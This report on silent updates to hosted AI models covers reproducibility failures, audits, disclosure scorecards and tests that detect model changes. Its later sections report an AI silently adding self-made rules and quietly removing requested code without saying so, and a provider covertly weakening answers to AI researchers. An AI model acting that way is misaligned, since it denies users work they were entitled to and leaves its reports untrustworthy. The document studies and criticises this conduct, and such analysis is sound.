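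The episode came less than five months after OpenAI had promised to announce even subtle updates. That promise covered updates to models, but a router can change which model a user gets without updating any of them. Users could ask which model had answered, but only those who already suspected a switch would think to ask. OpenAI later placed a "Used GPT-5" note under some diverted replies, which a user quotes in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025). The note makes a switch visible, but OpenAI itself supplies it. In June 2026 Fortune reported accusations that Anthropic had secretly limited what Claude Fable 5 would do for AI researchers and developers.

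### Who noticed, and what outsiders could check

| Layer and incident | Who noticed first | Delay | Proof available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI's testers before release, then users | 4 days until the rollback began | Saved conversations |
| System prompt: Grok, February 2025 | Users who read the prompt | Unknown | The line itself, which xAI confirmed |
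| System prompt: Grok, May 2025 | Users on X | About a day until xAI explained | Public replies, but not the altered prompt |
| System prompt: Grok, July 2025 | Unclear: xAI and users both saw the replies on 8 July | 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot | Public replies; the published prompts lacked the line xAI blamed |
| Serving software: Claude, August 2025 | Users | 35 days from the first bug to a notice with dates | Saved answers and a test for one of the bugs |
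| Product software and prompt: Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Users | 34, 15 and 4 days until Anthropic reversed or fixed each change | Examples that users could reproduce; the visible effort setting |
| Routing: ChatGPT, September 2025 | Users who inspected technical data | Unknown; at most 25 days if routing began after the announcement | A model name in the data, later a label on some replies |

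This list includes only changes that somebody noticed. Most were conspicuous. Grok's offensive remarks were public, and Thai characters in an English answer are easy to spot. Each user would have little reason to complain about a filter that refused slightly more medical questions, or a compressed model that made a few more arithmetic mistakes.

The post-mortems also mention changes that drew less attention. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since May 2024, but publicly explained in detail only the one that failed. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround that changed how its software chose tokens. The company described it nine months later, only because removing it had exposed another bug.

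Users may also blame an unlucky run of answers on an update that never happened, and Anthropic's denials in 2024 may have been correct. The number of known incidents is therefore a poor guide to how often silent updates happen. It is also a poor way to rank the companies, since Anthropic appears twice partly because it investigated its faults and published its findings.

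## What happens to research findings and safety audits when the model changes?

A study of a hosted model is useful only if readers can tell which system it tested. Ristea and Mavroudis split every finding about such a model into two claims. The first is that the tested system had some property, such as refusing requests for bomb-making instructions. The second is that people who later request the model by the same name will reach that system. A silent update can make the second claim false while the first stays true.

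### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis call a finding bound if a later reader can recover the system it was about, and unbound otherwise. They write r(*i*; *c*) for the configuration that the name *i* leads to in circumstances *c*, which include the date, the user and the region. A name is stable over a set of circumstances *C* if r(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. A finding is bound if the name still leads to a system and is stable over all the circumstances in which people intend to rely on the finding.

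Whether a finding is bound can therefore depend on what it is used for. From 5 September to 10 December 2024, the name deepseek-chat referred to DeepSeek's V2.5. As far as the company's log shows, a test from October was bound for anyone who used the name in November, when it still referred to V2.5, but not for anyone who used it in January. A reader who knew the date of the test could still look up the release and download its weights, because DeepSeek had published them. That would recover the model, but not the filters and software around it. For a closed model without a log, knowing the date would not help the reader identify the version tested.

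Programmers face a similar problem, and Ristea and Mavroudis compare three kinds of name in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. A branch name points to the newest version. A tag marks a particular release, but its owner can move it. Git computes a commit hash from the content, so the hash always identifies the same content. An alias for an AI model is like a branch name, and a snapshot is like a tag because it stays fixed only as long as the provider keeps its promise.

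### When a study fails to replicate

Suppose a laboratory reports that a model refused 90 of 100 dangerous requests. Six months later, a second team sends 100 similar requests to the same model name and counts 70 refusals, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The laboratory may have made a mistake, the second team may have used a different system prompt or counted refusals more strictly, or the provider may have changed the model. The second team can't tell from the counts alone which of these happened.

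If the model were a file on a disk, the second team could run the laboratory's original code on the original file. A result of 90 would suggest that the difference in method explains the mismatch, and a result of 70 would suggest a mistake in the first report. With a hosted model, the team can run that code only on today's system. If the result is 90, the difference in method is still probably the cause. If it is 70, either the first report was wrong or the model has changed, and the team can't find out which by testing today's system further. The laboratory's saved answers would help, since anyone could recount the refusals in them.

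Ristea and Mavroudis think the damage is worst in research on mental health and on misuse such as cyberattacks, where independent replication is an important safeguard. For example, a team that repeated the August 2025 test of gpt-5-chat-latest on delusional conversations in October would have found roughly the opposite result, and might have concluded that the first team had exaggerated.

### How many published studies can others repeat?

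In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published work on commercial models. They started with 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences of 2024, 78 from ICSE and seven from ASE that had earned a badge for sharing their materials. Of the 85, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete, and the team could get only five of the 18 to work. They repeated each of these five experiments up to 30 times, or until they had spent about $500. None of the five studies reproduced fully, though two did in part.

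| Task in the original study | One original result | 95% range in the repeats | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python programs into other languages | 79.9% correct | 45.6–55.3% | Original unstated; repeat used gpt-4-0613 |
| Summarising PHP code | Score of 19.99 | 16.6–17.0 | Original unstated; repeat used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 |
| Writing regular expressions (search patterns for text) | Score of 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 | Original from June 2023; repeat used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 |
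| Finding security flaws in C and C++ code | 51.8% accuracy | 50.3–53.8% | Original unstated; repeat used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 |
| Parsing software logs | Score of 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 | Original stated |

Angermeir and colleagues repeated the study of regular expressions with a later version of GPT-3.5 than the paper had named, and they had to rebuild missing evaluation code from the documentation. Of the 26 results, 21 fell outside the range of the repeats. The cause could have been the newer model, the rebuilt code or an error in the original study.

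A different version may also reverse a study's conclusion. The paper on summarising code reported that its proposed method of adding information to the prompt improved the summaries. In the repeat, the method still helped slightly with Java but did worse than the simpler method for Python and PHP. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that the newer model needed different prompts.

Results can also vary widely by chance. In the study of security flaws, one measure of accuracy ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs of the same setup, so a researcher who ran it only once could have reported almost any figure in that range.

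But most of the 85 papers had more ordinary problems. Thirty-five provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to recover the experiment. Eight did not name the model beyond terms such as "ChatGPT". Of the 18 more promising papers, six had missing files, six had clashing software versions, five had faulty code and five used models that had been withdrawn. Withdrawn models were the only obstacle specific to commercial AI. When a model is withdrawn, its name no longer leads to any system, so a finding about it is unbound in Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, even though the provider announced the withdrawal.

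Angermeir and colleagues could not test OpenAI's promise that its snapshots stay the same, because too few of the studies recorded which snapshot they used. They also did not find that naming the version made a study easier to reproduce, although five studies are too few to rule that out. Their work is strong evidence that outsiders can rarely check published results on hosted models, but it only weakly supports the idea that silent updates are the main reason.

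*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) requires researchers to report the exact model version, the settings they chose and the date of the experiment. It recommends also reporting the default settings, any fingerprint the provider supplies and, for a compressed model, the compression method. It advises researchers to keep the raw outputs and to test an open model for comparison.

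These habits would have spared Angermeir's team a lot of guesswork. But according to the guidelines, a provider's fingerprint can only flag a change, not restore the earlier configuration. The open model is therefore especially useful. If a second team reproduces the original result with the open model but not with the closed one, its method is probably sound. In that case, the closed model has probably changed, or the first team made an error that affected only that part of the study.

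### Audits before release

Some companies let an outside auditor examine a model before they release it. The auditor then needs to know whether the public got the same model, and when it later changes. If a model's name reliably identified one version, a regulator could check whether today's system is the one that passed, and order a new audit only if it wasn't. Because the name doesn't do this, Ristea and Mavroudis say the regulator can either order audits on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has changed, or treat every answer as coming from an unaudited system.

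Both options are expensive, and scheduled audits can miss changes made between them. Quarterly audits would probably have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI began withdrawing after four days.

An update will invalidate some findings but not others. If a provider updates only a safety classifier, an audit's findings about the model's capabilities might still hold, but the measured refusal rate might no longer be accurate. Auditors could make their reports easier to reuse by stating which parts of the served configuration each finding depends on.

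### One name, two hosts

The same doubt arises when two companies serve one model at the same time. *The name is not the model*, a single author's experiment from June 2026, compared access to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts. The author sent the same 100 harmful requests through both at once, with a system prompt that told the model to be as helpful as possible. Eleven AI models then graded the replies. The median grader judged that the model had complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

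Almost all the gap came from requests about subjects such as fraud, hacking and misinformation. On the 14 most dangerous requests, about subjects such as explosives and poisoning, neither route complied more than twice. An auditor who had tested only those 14 would have found the two routes about equally safe.

The author then selected two routes within OpenRouter that reported the same dated version. On a simpler measure of compliance, one route scored about 27% and the other a few per cent. Compliance under the dated name also fell on that measure, from 57% to 19% over twelve days.

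The experiment covers one model and one reseller, OpenRouter, which supplied the route labels itself. When the author repeated the test, 36 of the 100 decisions flipped, although the total stayed at 57%. The author cannot tell whether the routes differed in their weights, instructions or something else. The cause hardly matters to an auditor, because a test of Google's API would have given OpenRouter's customers far too much confidence in any case.

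Abraham and Bucknall found that hosts also retire models at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Such a delay can help a researcher who needs to repeat an old test, if the two companies' configurations are similar enough.

### Users who cannot tell why an answer changed

People who use a system every day learn when to trust it, and an update can make that experience misleading. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines what happens when even an expert cannot explain why the same input now gives a different output. Suppose a doctor's software rated a scan as low risk last month and rates the same scan as high risk today. The doctor could learn from a version number that the software had changed, but not why the rating had changed or which rating to believe.

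Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways this can happen. The provider may have kept no usable record of the change. It may have a record that the doctor cannot get in time, for instance because it is buried in technical files. Or the doctor may have the record but be unable to use it during an emergency because it is too long or too technical.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds, so that users hear about changes large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. Users told about every change would soon stop reading the notices, and a frozen system would fall out of date. The argument is philosophical, with a medical illustration, and it leaves open where the thresholds should lie. But it is a good reason not to treat one record as enough for everybody, since an auditor may need an entry for every change and a doctor needs a few warnings in plain language.

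### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much of this information companies publish. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety tests. They applied it to nine providers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points and Meta lowest with 8.

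They checked the public documentation of seven hosting companies against four further criteria. Six companies met three of the four (75%) and Fireworks AI met two (50%). These scores are not comparable with the providers' average because the criteria were different.

The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
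| Safety results expressed in numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can select | 5 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to link a reply to the evaluation of the system that produced it | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

Most of these companies evidently test their models and publish results, but they don't connect those results to the system that customers use. Eight of the nine keep a changelog, but Abraham and Bucknall found that these cover new models and prices much better than changes to existing models. Only two flag changes that affect safety. None of the seven providers with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses, so an auditor who tests a model through the API cannot be sure that the chatbot's users get the same one.

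Anthropic partly identifies the snapshot it evaluated. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes the model and its safety tests, the company says it tested the final released version. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it doesn't measure the product on sale.

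The zero for linking a reply to an evaluation depends on how strictly one reads the question. The scoring guide's criterion is whether someone can use public information to match a deployed model to a published evaluation. Anthropic nearly meets this criterion, since its model IDs refer to fixed weights and its system card covers the released version. In explaining the zero, Abraham and Bucknall apply a stricter standard, under which outsiders must be able to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters behind a reply match those in the evaluation. No provider could meet that standard through better documentation, because readers would still have to trust what the provider wrote.

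One person scored all the providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore them, so a second rater might have reached different totals. The zeros are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched the documentation, archived pages and software guides for counterexamples. They used only public documents and ordinary API access, so a low score means that outsiders cannot find the information. The company may still keep good records internally.

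A second review reached a similar result. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, checked the public documentation of seven developers and six hosts for three things: a version number for the system in the safety evaluation, a version number that customers can see when they use the API, and an explanation of which changes lead to a new evaluation or limit the old one. None of the 13 companies provided all three. This result is harder to excuse than a failure on the Scorecard's strictest test, because a company could meet this standard just by publishing more.

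The ICML paper also reports four small experiments on deployed models:

- **Type of response:** some replies steered the user towards something safer without refusing. A test that counts only refusals would miss them.
- **Host:** DeepSeek V3 behaved differently depending on which company's endpoint (the address that receives API requests) answered.
- **Language:** one deployment behaved differently in different languages.
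- **Time:** answers varied over 30 days of repeated questions under settings meant to remove randomness.

The language result could occur without any change to the model, since one fixed set of weights can easily be more cautious in English than in another language. The 30-day result is closer to what a silent update would produce, but busy servers can also alter answers, even when random sampling is off. The paper therefore does not attribute the variation to a particular cause. Without a public link between these replies and the evaluated system, readers cannot tell whether the replies fell outside what the original safety tests covered.

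### Checking one GPT-5 result

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the Scorecard. OpenAI's 40-page system card gives safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers can select a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not state which snapshot produced its scores, so an auditor who wants to check a score has to guess. If the auditor's own score is lower, the cause could be an error by OpenAI, a different method, a later change to the system or a wrong guess about the snapshot.

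OpenAI could add the snapshot's name to the card so that the auditor would not have to guess which name to test. The auditor would still have to trust OpenAI that the name leads to the same weights, instructions and filters as before. Even system_fingerprint, the backend identifier in some of OpenAI's replies, would not confirm this.

The rules in force at the time of a test are also hard to establish. OpenAI's usage policies apply to its whole service and are not tied to a model version. An auditor who finds that GPT-5 now answers a question it once refused cannot tell from the system card which policy applied during the original test, so the new answer might reflect a deliberate change in the rules or a fault in the model.

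### Terms of service that restrict testing

Outsiders could partly make up for missing documentation by running their own tests, but a provider's terms of service may discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking, which means comparing models on standard tests. Cohere has the clearest terms, which forbid using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", even though it came second in the Scorecard. Among the hosts, Together AI's terms prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

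The terms of the other five providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their services to compete with them. Abraham and Bucknall think this could plausibly cover benchmarking, but it is a much weaker obstacle than an explicit ban. A university that measures refusal rates is not obviously building a competing product, and researchers have published many tests of these companies' models.

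The companies enforce such terms against rivals. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among the reasons. An academic team might reasonably worry about losing its account halfway through a year-long study, even if no company has threatened it. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing and rules on which changes providers must disclose.

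### Do Replicate's hashes solve the problem?

Abraham and Bucknall's best counterexample is Replicate, which lets customers keep requesting old versions of a model by hash. Abraham and Bucknall say an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that Replicate is serving an identical copy.

That claim is too strong, because a hash is proof only for someone who can compute it from the file. If Replicate sends a customer the file, the customer can compute the hash and compare it with the label. But a customer who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the file that the server loaded, so a dishonest or faulty host could display the old hash while running a different model without the customer noticing.

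Replicate's hashes also don't help with every model it offers. Replicate's *Official models* says the company keeps these models "always up to date with the latest version of the model". Replicate promises to keep the format of requests and replies stable, which protects customers' software from breaking. The answers can still change, so an official model's name works like an alias.

Hashes are still better than a name such as "GPT-4". If Replicate is honest and its software works, a researcher can return to the same version months later, which would have saved Angermeir's team from guessing. Because a hash refers to one exact set of files, it also makes it easier to hold the host responsible for a false statement. But an outsider would need evidence from the answers or from the machine that produced them to detect one.

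## When can a provider defend keeping a change secret?

Most of the undisclosed changes described so far came from bugs, haste or poor communication. In June 2026, with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately hid something and published its reasons, which makes the case for secrecy easier to judge.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but with extra safeguards for public use. Most of these safeguards were visible to users. If a request concerned hacking, biology or chemistry, or looked like distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice.

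Anthropic treated requests for help with building frontier models, the most capable AI systems, differently. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording, which said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic named three methods. It could modify the prompt, so that the model read different text from what the user sent. It could use steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights that a provider can switch on for selected requests. An engineer who asked how to spread a training run across thousands of chips might have received a plausible but weaker plan, with no sign that Anthropic had intervened.

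Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If each of those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would have affected roughly 30% of it or more. The real share was probably lower, because companies that build AI models tend to be heavy users, but the overall average is still a poor measure of the effect on these organisations.

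This was not a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because Anthropic published the policy under the model's name on the day of release. But Anthropic hid each use of the policy, so even someone who had read the relevant paragraph of the 319-page card could not tell whether the safeguard had weakened the answer they received.

Criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on 10 June that Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. Anthropic gave the same apology to Wired. It then posted a longer explanation on X, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

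| What a user could learn | Original safeguard | Revised safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| That Anthropic limits this kind of help | Yes, from the system card | Yes, from the system card |
| How the limit works | Three methods, in general terms | Opus answers, or the API refuses |
| Exactly which requests trigger it | No, only examples of topics | No, only examples of topics |
| Whether it affected a particular answer | No | Yes |

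In the chat apps, the revised safeguard now sends the request to Opus and tells the user so. The API blocks the request by default and returns a refusal category. A developer who opts for automatic fallback can see in the response that the fallback happened.

Anthropic also rewrote the system card. According to its 11 June changelog, the company replaced the description of the original safeguards and removed a footnote about how models behaved with them, which it considered "no longer relevant". The footnote was still relevant to anyone who had used Fable 5 for AI research since its release. The revised section on safeguards omits the three methods and the traffic estimate. A later passage still mentions "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and discloses that early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. Readers now depend on copies such as Willison's for the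 original wording.

The timing of the switch is also vague. Anthropic announced on X that visible fallback would begin "this week", and the changelog gives a date but no time. Someone who received a poor answer on 11 June cannot tell from these statements whether the hidden safeguard was still running.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic had different reasons for limiting this help and for hiding the limit. It wanted the limit because Claude might speed up developers whose systems would pose similar risks without comparable safeguards, though it wrote that it was uncertain how severe those risks were. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but automatic enforcement would also stop the developers most willing to break those terms.

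Anthropic hid the limit because people can probe a visible safeguard to find its gaps, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. It argued that an invisible safeguard could target fewer requests, produce very few false alarms and be ready sooner.

Some evidence suggests that this trade-off was real. When Anthropic reversed the policy, it warned Fortune that users might see more false alarms while it refined its classifiers. At launch, it had reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no visible fallback, so up to 5% may have involved one. That upper limit is far higher than 0.03% of traffic, but the two figures count different things and cover different subjects, so they only roughly indicate how much more often a visible safeguard interrupts people.

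Several critics objected to the limit itself, so their objections apply equally to a safeguard that users are told about. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, told followers that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the gap in power grew. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that medical researchers who use AI would also get worse help.

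In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued against hiding the change. Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for hacking and biology, even if they frustrated users. But Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI" and could not trust it for work on building models. Lambert also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research, which the company adopted within two days. Lambert praised the quick reversal but did not think it fully restored trust. Willison also welcomed the reversal, but would have preferred Anthropic to stop refusing AI research requests altogether.

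Goldman reports that AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic joined the criticism. Their work can resemble what Anthropic wanted to slow down, since someone studying how dangerous behaviour arises in training may need the same code as a company building a rival model. A researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 could not tell whether it was an ordinary mistake or an intervention, so even researchers whom the safeguard never affected had reason to doubt their results.

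The safeguard could also have distorted studies of Fable 5 itself. An outsider measuring how much the model could speed up AI development would have sent the kinds of request that triggered the safeguard, and might have published a score that was too low.

None of the critics whom Goldman quotes identified an answer that the safeguard had weakened. This is poor evidence that it did no harm, because Anthropic designed it so that users would not recognise such an answer. Lambert's argument is therefore hard to dismiss. Anthropic hoped to keep false alarms few, which would have been good for users on average, but no individual user could have checked whether the safeguard had wrongly weakened their answers.

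### The general case for silence

Providers sometimes have to change a model before they can explain why. A company that finds its model giving dangerous advice should fix it immediately, and OpenAI had good reason to edit GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night before it had finished investigating. But writing a dated notice that the prompt has changed takes a minute, and the explanation can follow. Urgency is also a weak defence of Fable 5's hidden safeguard, because Anthropic was hurrying to release a product, not to stop harm already happening. It soon had a visible alternative, although Anthropic admits that it put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

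Protecting safeguards from attackers is a better reason for secrecy. Someone who wants forbidden help can send a request, see the fallback notice, change the wording and try again until the notice disappears. Each attempt reveals a little more about which requests trigger the fallback. If the provider weakens the answer without saying so, the attacker gets no such signal.

However, hiding the intervention works least well against the people it is meant to stop. Unlike a student with one question, a well-funded laboratory can run the code that Fable 5 writes, compare it with another model's and notice that something is wrong. Visible safeguards can also survive probing. Fable 5's safeguards against hacking were visible from the start, and Anthropic concluded from its own and outside tests that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

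A provider can usually protect a safeguard by keeping its rules, thresholds and training examples secret, while still telling users when it acts. These notices give attackers some information, but the provider can limit repeated attempts or close suspicious accounts. Hiding whether the safeguard acted harms honest users much more than hiding its rules, because they may unknowingly build on a weakened answer. With Fable 5, Anthropic published the general methods but hid their use, so attackers had a description of the defence while honest users could not tell whether it had affected their answers.

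Visible fallbacks also help people interpret test results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 finished the task, which is a likely reason for the lower score. If the fallbacks had been invisible, an outside tester would have seen only that Fable 5 scored slightly worse.

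Trade secrets are a reason to withhold the details of a change. A rival might learn something useful from a system prompt or a routing method, but it would learn very little from a notice that "the system prompt changed on 3 March". The timing of many such notices might reveal that a company was preparing a new product. A provider could reduce that risk by publishing notices in daily batches.

Finally, providers make too many small changes to announce each one to everybody. Ferrario and Hatherley's thresholds would limit the alerts that users receive, but a provider could still publish a machine-readable list of every change. The list needs to be complete because providers misjudge which changes matter. OpenAI expected the flattering version of GPT-4o to be only subtly different. Anthropic's early tests of a word limit in Claude Code showed no harm, yet that limit was one of three changes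 behind the problems reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026).

### Committing now and explaining later

A provider with a good reason to withhold details can publish a cryptographic commitment to them at once and the details later. On the day of the change, it writes a full description that includes any new prompt, the hashes of any new weights, the kinds of request affected and the reason. It publishes the commitment that day with the date and the model's name, and reveals the description perhaps six months later.

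Anthropic could have published a commitment to the exact rules of its hidden safeguard on 9 June. Once it opened the commitment, safety researchers could have checked whether the rules covered their kind of work without relying on a revised system card or someone's copy of the first one.

A provider could exploit this method by never publishing the description, so it needs to accept a deadline in advance or answer to a regulator who can enforce one. The provider could also commit to several descriptions of the same change and later reveal only the most flattering one. Numbering the commitments, allowing only one per change and requiring the provider to reveal them all would prevent this. The method doesn't stop a provider from writing a false description, but the provider could not quietly replace it when the facts came out.

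Even an honest description of the rules would not tell users whether a safeguard had affected a particular answer. A provider could record this by attaching a sealed label to every reply. The label would be a commitment to the word "normal" or "limited", made with a new random number each time. Because every reply would carry a label, an attacker would learn nothing from it until the provider revealed the contents, perhaps 30 days later.

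A researcher could then repeat any experiments that had relied on limited answers. But 30 days is too long for someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Delayed disclosure is a poor substitute for immediate notice when people are likely to act on an answer straight away.

### The sabotage accusations of November 2026

The June policy made later suspicions easier to believe. On 24 November 2026 Pietro Schirano, a developer who lists past contract work for Anthropic, claimed on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic's spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during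 training, leaving it roughly as capable as Opus 5.5.

Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI, made a more specific accusation. He wanted Claude to build racial and IQ filters into the company's product, and he wrote that the model had "silently added rules" to ignore users' stated skin-tone preferences and had intentionally sabotaged the software that estimated IQ. In the records he posted, Claude seemed to agree to add the race policy, then removed it without reporting the removal. Some people were uneasy about the product, and Claude could have refused to build it. If it had refused openly, Kozloski would have known what his software did.

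On 27 November Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. He wrote that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. He also pointed out that people were sharing screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 system card.

Kozloski's best evidence would be complete session logs and the history of the code. Together they could show that Claude removed something he had asked for without telling him, but not why. A hidden instruction from Anthropic, a habit learned in training and a self-imposed rule could all produce the same edits. Repeating the task many times, with and without the controversial features, would show whether those features triggered the behaviour, though it would not reveal whether Anthropic intended it. Schirano's report that Claude admits to "a mistake" when challenged adds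 little, because models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable.

Anthropic could let an independent examiner see the prompts, steering settings and extra weights it used for Kozloski's requests. If the company had committed to those records at the time, the examiner could also rule out later editing. This examination would provide good evidence for the claim that Anthropic does not degrade answers at serving time. The denial about training is harder to support, because a model can learn to undermine some kinds of work without anyone intending it. To check that denial, the examiner would need to study the training data and run new tests on the model. A limit Anthropic builds into the weights, as it did with Fable 5.2's research skills, would not appear in a log of prompts, filters and routes.

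## Can outsiders detect a change just by querying the model?

Changelogs, Replicate's hashes and OpenAI's system_fingerprint all come from the provider, so an outsider who wants independent evidence has to send the model questions and look for changes in its answers. Since 2024 researchers have made such tests much cheaper, and one test can check a model every hour for less than a dollar a year.

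### Comparing two samples of answers

Even an unchanged model gives varying answers, so an auditor collects many answers at two different times and tests whether the samples differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose a prompt makes a model start its reply with token A half the time and token B the other half. An auditor sends the prompt 50 times in March and gets A 25 times, then sends it 50 times in April and gets A 40 times. A's share has risen from 50% to 80%, a difference of 0.30. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such shares, is √(0.5 × 0.5/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 0.09. The observed difference is about three times that, and an unchanged model would produce one that large less than once in 500 comparisons. With only ten requests each month, the same percentages would be 1.5 standard errors apart, which happens by chance fairly often.

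Most answers are longer than one token, and two long answers are rarely identical, so counting exact matches doesn't work. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is based on how similar the answers are to one another. Let *P* and *Q* be the two sources of answers, and let *k* be a score for the similarity of two answers:

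MMD = (average *k* for two answers from *P*) + (average *k* for two answers from *Q*) − 2 × (average *k* for one answer from each)

Gao and colleagues let *k* count the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. If nothing has changed, answers from different samples are as similar as answers from the same sample, and the terms cancel. In the example, *k* is 1 if two tokens match and 0 if they don't. Two March answers match with probability 0.5, two April answers with probability 0.68, and a March answer and an April answer with probability 0.5. The MMD is therefore 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

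The auditor can use a permutation test to check whether a value is too large to be chance. The auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD, repeating the split and calculation hundreds of times. If the random groups almost never produce a value as large as the original, the two sources probably differ.

Gao and colleagues first tried the method on changes they had made themselves, such as quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text). With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4%, so it would miss a typical change almost a quarter of the time.

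They then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Measured by MMD, Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. MMD measures difference rather than quality, so Perplexity's answers were not necessarily worse. On programming problems, differences in accuracy explained only about 39% of the variation in MMD.

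Percy Liang, one of the three authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider received the results before publication. The team released its code and data, so others can check the analysis.

### Ranking answers against a trusted copy

A provider might notice an auditor who keeps sending the same prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending each of 100 ordinary user questions only once. The auditor also runs a trusted copy of the model, which answers every question 100 times.

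The auditor scores each answer by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens its words come, then ranks the API's answer among the 100 local ones. If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over 100 questions the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, the models probably differ. To measure the bunching, the test sorts the *n* ranks and adds up the squared distance between each one and its place in a perfectly even spread, which is (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) for the *i*th rank.

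Zhu and colleagues replaced varying shares of a model's answers, from none to all, with answers from an altered model, and averaged the test's power (its chance of detecting the change) across those shares. Average power was 86% to 90% when hidden instructions told the model to ignore its safety rules, and 39% to 64% when the model was compressed to 4 bits. For 8-bit versions, it was 13% for one model and 5% for two others. The test has a 5% false-alarm rate, so it did no better than guessing on those two.

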